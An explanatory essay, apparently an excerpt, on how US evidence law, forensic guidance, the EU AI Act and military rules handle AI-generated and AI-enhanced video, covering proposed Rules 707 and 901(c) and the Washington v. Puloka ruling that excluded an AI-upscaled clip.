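Original footage has to meet the lowest standard. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party says it is. A drone pilot can usually meet this standard by testifying that the file is a recording of their flight. Meeting it doesn't settle what the video shows, so the jury still has to decide, for example, whether a man in a field is carrying a rifle or a spade.

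AI-generated video makes this standard less safe, because a witness may sincerely believe that a fake is genuine. The committee has drafted a possible new rule, 901(c), for disputes over whether a video is an AI fake. Anyone claiming that it is would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the video would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

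The committee is keeping this draft in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey had dealt with the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) gives the total surveyed as 931, so the share was 1.6%. But judges could report only the fakes that someone had questioned, so the survey would miss any that fooled everyone.

In September 2025, a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated video of a witness.

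### Why cross-examination does not reach software

A lawyer can ask a human analyst how long they watched the video, what they had heard beforehand and why they wrote "armed". Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning second-hand reports of what someone said, because the original speaker isn't in court to answer such questions. Furman writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

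A lawyer could type the same questions into a video-language model, but its reply would be newly generated text, not a record of how it produced the first answer. The person who ran the software may not know how it produced that answer either. Furman gives the example of a witness who presents a face-recognition result but only pressed the button.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, so courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. This could work even though software can't be cross-examined, because the hearsay rule also keeps out statements by people who never come to court.

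The opposing side can test a machine's reading by running the same clip again to see whether the answer changes, or by trying the software on footage with known contents. Both tests require access to the software, or at least to details about it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to information about the face-recognition software used in his case.

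When AI drafts a police report, a lawyer can still cross-examine the officer who signed it, but by then the officer may remember the report better than the event. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose that AI helped write a report, keep the first draft and have the officer verify the report. The first draft is a better safeguard than the officer's verification, because an officer could sign without watching the footage again. A defence lawyer can compare the draft with the final report and the video to see which errors the officer caught.

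### The enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka*

Washington State charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting at a sports bar. He argued that he had fired in self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, but the video was blurry and low-resolution. Puloka's lawyers wanted to show the jury a version enhanced with AI.

Their expert had processed the clip with Topaz Video AI, which increases resolution and sharpens edges, and then with an Adobe editing program. He enhanced seven videos in total, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. He was a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that the expert did not know which videos the model was trained on or whether it used generative AI.

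The state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and that the algorithm had generated most of them. He said the software had added information and removed some of what the camera had recorded. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that he also found altered shapes and colours.

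Any method that enlarges a picture this much, including those that forensic analysts accept, has to calculate about 94% of the pixels, so the number of added pixels is a weaker objection than it sounds. The important difference is how the method calculates them. Bilinear interpolation, a conventional method, fills the space between a dark pixel and a light one with intermediate greys, and anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result. A generative model may instead draw a sharp edge there because similar pictures in its training data had one.

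A sharper picture can also be less accurate. Resch cites a 2024 proof, published at the AI research conference NeurIPS, that perfectly realistic restoration at least doubles the uncertainty inherent in the problem. For example, if a blurred pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1), mid-grey (0.5) is always wrong by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A realistic picture must show black or white. It is exactly right half the time and wrong by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5, twice as large. The jury would see a clear edge and have no way of knowing that it was a guess.

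On 29 March 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts follow the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. Many video producers use such enhancement tools, but the judge decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not peer-reviewed or accepted this tool and could not reproduce its results.

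The judge also found that the video might confuse the jury and lead to a trial within a trial about the software. The judge wrote that the tool used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Both sides could still use the original clip. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole.

The defence had offered no validation tests, so the court could not tell how often the software invented or removed important details. Its ruling does not establish that the enhanced video misrepresented the shooting. Researchers could measure how often such errors occur by filming staged scenes in high resolution, degrading the video, enhancing it and comparing the result with the original.

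A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. But Resch, whose article advises defence lawyers, knew of no published US decision that had approved video enhanced with generative AI as trial evidence. He recommends arguing that such a video isn't a "duplicate" under the federal rules, because a duplicate has to reproduce the original accurately.

### Forensic guidance

The state's expert relied partly on warnings from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include US law enforcement agencies that examine video. The group's guidance on resizing describes conventional methods that analysts can document, repeat and explain. Resch quotes its warning that machine learning makes the processing steps hard to identify and to replicate accurately.

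SWGDE's overview, *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis*, takes no position for or against AI. But it recommends that a properly trained examiner confirm a result before anyone acts on it, because some face-recognition software is biased.

The recommendation requires an examiner with relevant training. But the examiner could follow it while knowing which face the software ranked first. The check would be more independent if the examiner saw several similar faces without knowing which one the software chose, though all of them might still resemble the culprit.

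### The text of proposed Rule 707

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge may admit expert testimony only after finding it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably. If an expert relies on AI, the judge can examine the AI under this rule. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements when a party offers the AI's output without an expert.

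According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. That version covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters thought was too broad. The revised draft of May 2026 covers artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

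The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The accompanying note lists questions for judges to consider that would be useful for drone video: whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether someone can reproduce its output. Under this approach, good test results on street-camera footage would be weak support for a face match from a drone 120 metres up.

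The rule covers AI output only if the same statement from a witness would count as expert testimony, and this limit could matter for video. The rule would probably cover a face match, but it might not cover a label such as "car", because an ordinary witness can recognise a car. It might also not cover a sentence saying that a man handed over a bag, which is the kind of event that video-language models sometimes invent.

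### Arguments for and against the rule

The committee mainly argues that a party shouldn't be able to avoid the reliability test for experts by leaving the expert out. The American Bar Association considers the proposed rule redundant because existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supports the goal but argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony.

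Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejected the related criticism that the rule would encourage the use of AI evidence without experts. She replied that courts can already admit such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The revised draft also partly addresses this criticism because it would ordinarily require an expert.

People also disagree about whether the problem exists yet. A witness quoted in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

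Both claims could be true. Face matching and object detection are usually not generative AI, so the witness's search could have missed them. A case law search also covers only disputes that a judge wrote about, and many criminal cases end in a guilty plea before anyone challenges the evidence.

### Where the proposal stands

As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force. On 7 May, the committee decided to take no action on it for now and to consult technology experts. It agreed that the revised version would need another period of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect, or mid-2029 at the earliest.

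The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's undated article *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, federal judges have to apply the existing rules on experts, authenticity and unfair prejudice.

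### What jurors may do with the evidence

If a judge admits AI evidence, jurors decide how much weight it deserves. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an argument that the rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't. The experiment by Pearson and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since participants correctly identified faces as real or artificial only about two-thirds of the time.

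Experiments on slow-motion video suggest that the way an unaltered recording is presented can mislead jurors. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people surveillance footage of a real killing or replays of violent contact in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 people, viewers judged the actions more intentional in slow motion than at normal speed. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

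Jurors who see an AI-enhanced video alongside the original might also remain influenced by the enhanced version. The slow-motion experiments are only indirect evidence of this, because they did not involve AI and slow motion adds no new detail. A direct test would compare the verdicts of mock jurors who saw the same case with the original clip, a conventional enlargement, or an AI-enhanced version that wrongly shows a weapon.

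The committee's note on Rule 707 suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. This is sensible, but in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, wrong AI verdicts made people less accurate despite a warning.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Providers must enable the people in charge to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard that output and stop the system. These requirements let a reviewer reject a machine's reading of video, but they don't require the reviewer to judge the footage before seeing that reading.

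The Act has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in surveillance video. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply to many of the most serious uses.

Even where the rule applies, the second check may add little, because both people see the match the software suggested and the same resemblance may fool them both.

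The list of high-risk uses also includes some software that helps police assess the reliability of evidence or helps courts interpret facts. A detector used only to find lost hikers would probably fall outside the list. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The version passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Under that timetable, police forces would not yet have to follow the two-person rule.

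### Human judgement in the use of force

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo realistic testing. It does not set a minimum review time or require an operator to identify the target without the machine's help. Because the directive regulates weapons, it also appears not to cover much of what Maven does, such as recommending targets to people who then decide.

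A 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. The declaration isn't legally binding, and a trained officer could still spend only a few seconds approving each target.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, comes closer to requiring an independent check. It requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty concerns the target itself, so a planner can't fulfil it merely by confirming what the software displayed. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

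What counts as feasible depends partly on the time and information available, and commanders may have less of both in a fast campaign. But for a fixed building such as the school in Minab, a planner could have compared the target record with a recent satellite image. That check would not have relied on the old database entry, whether or not AI had selected the target.
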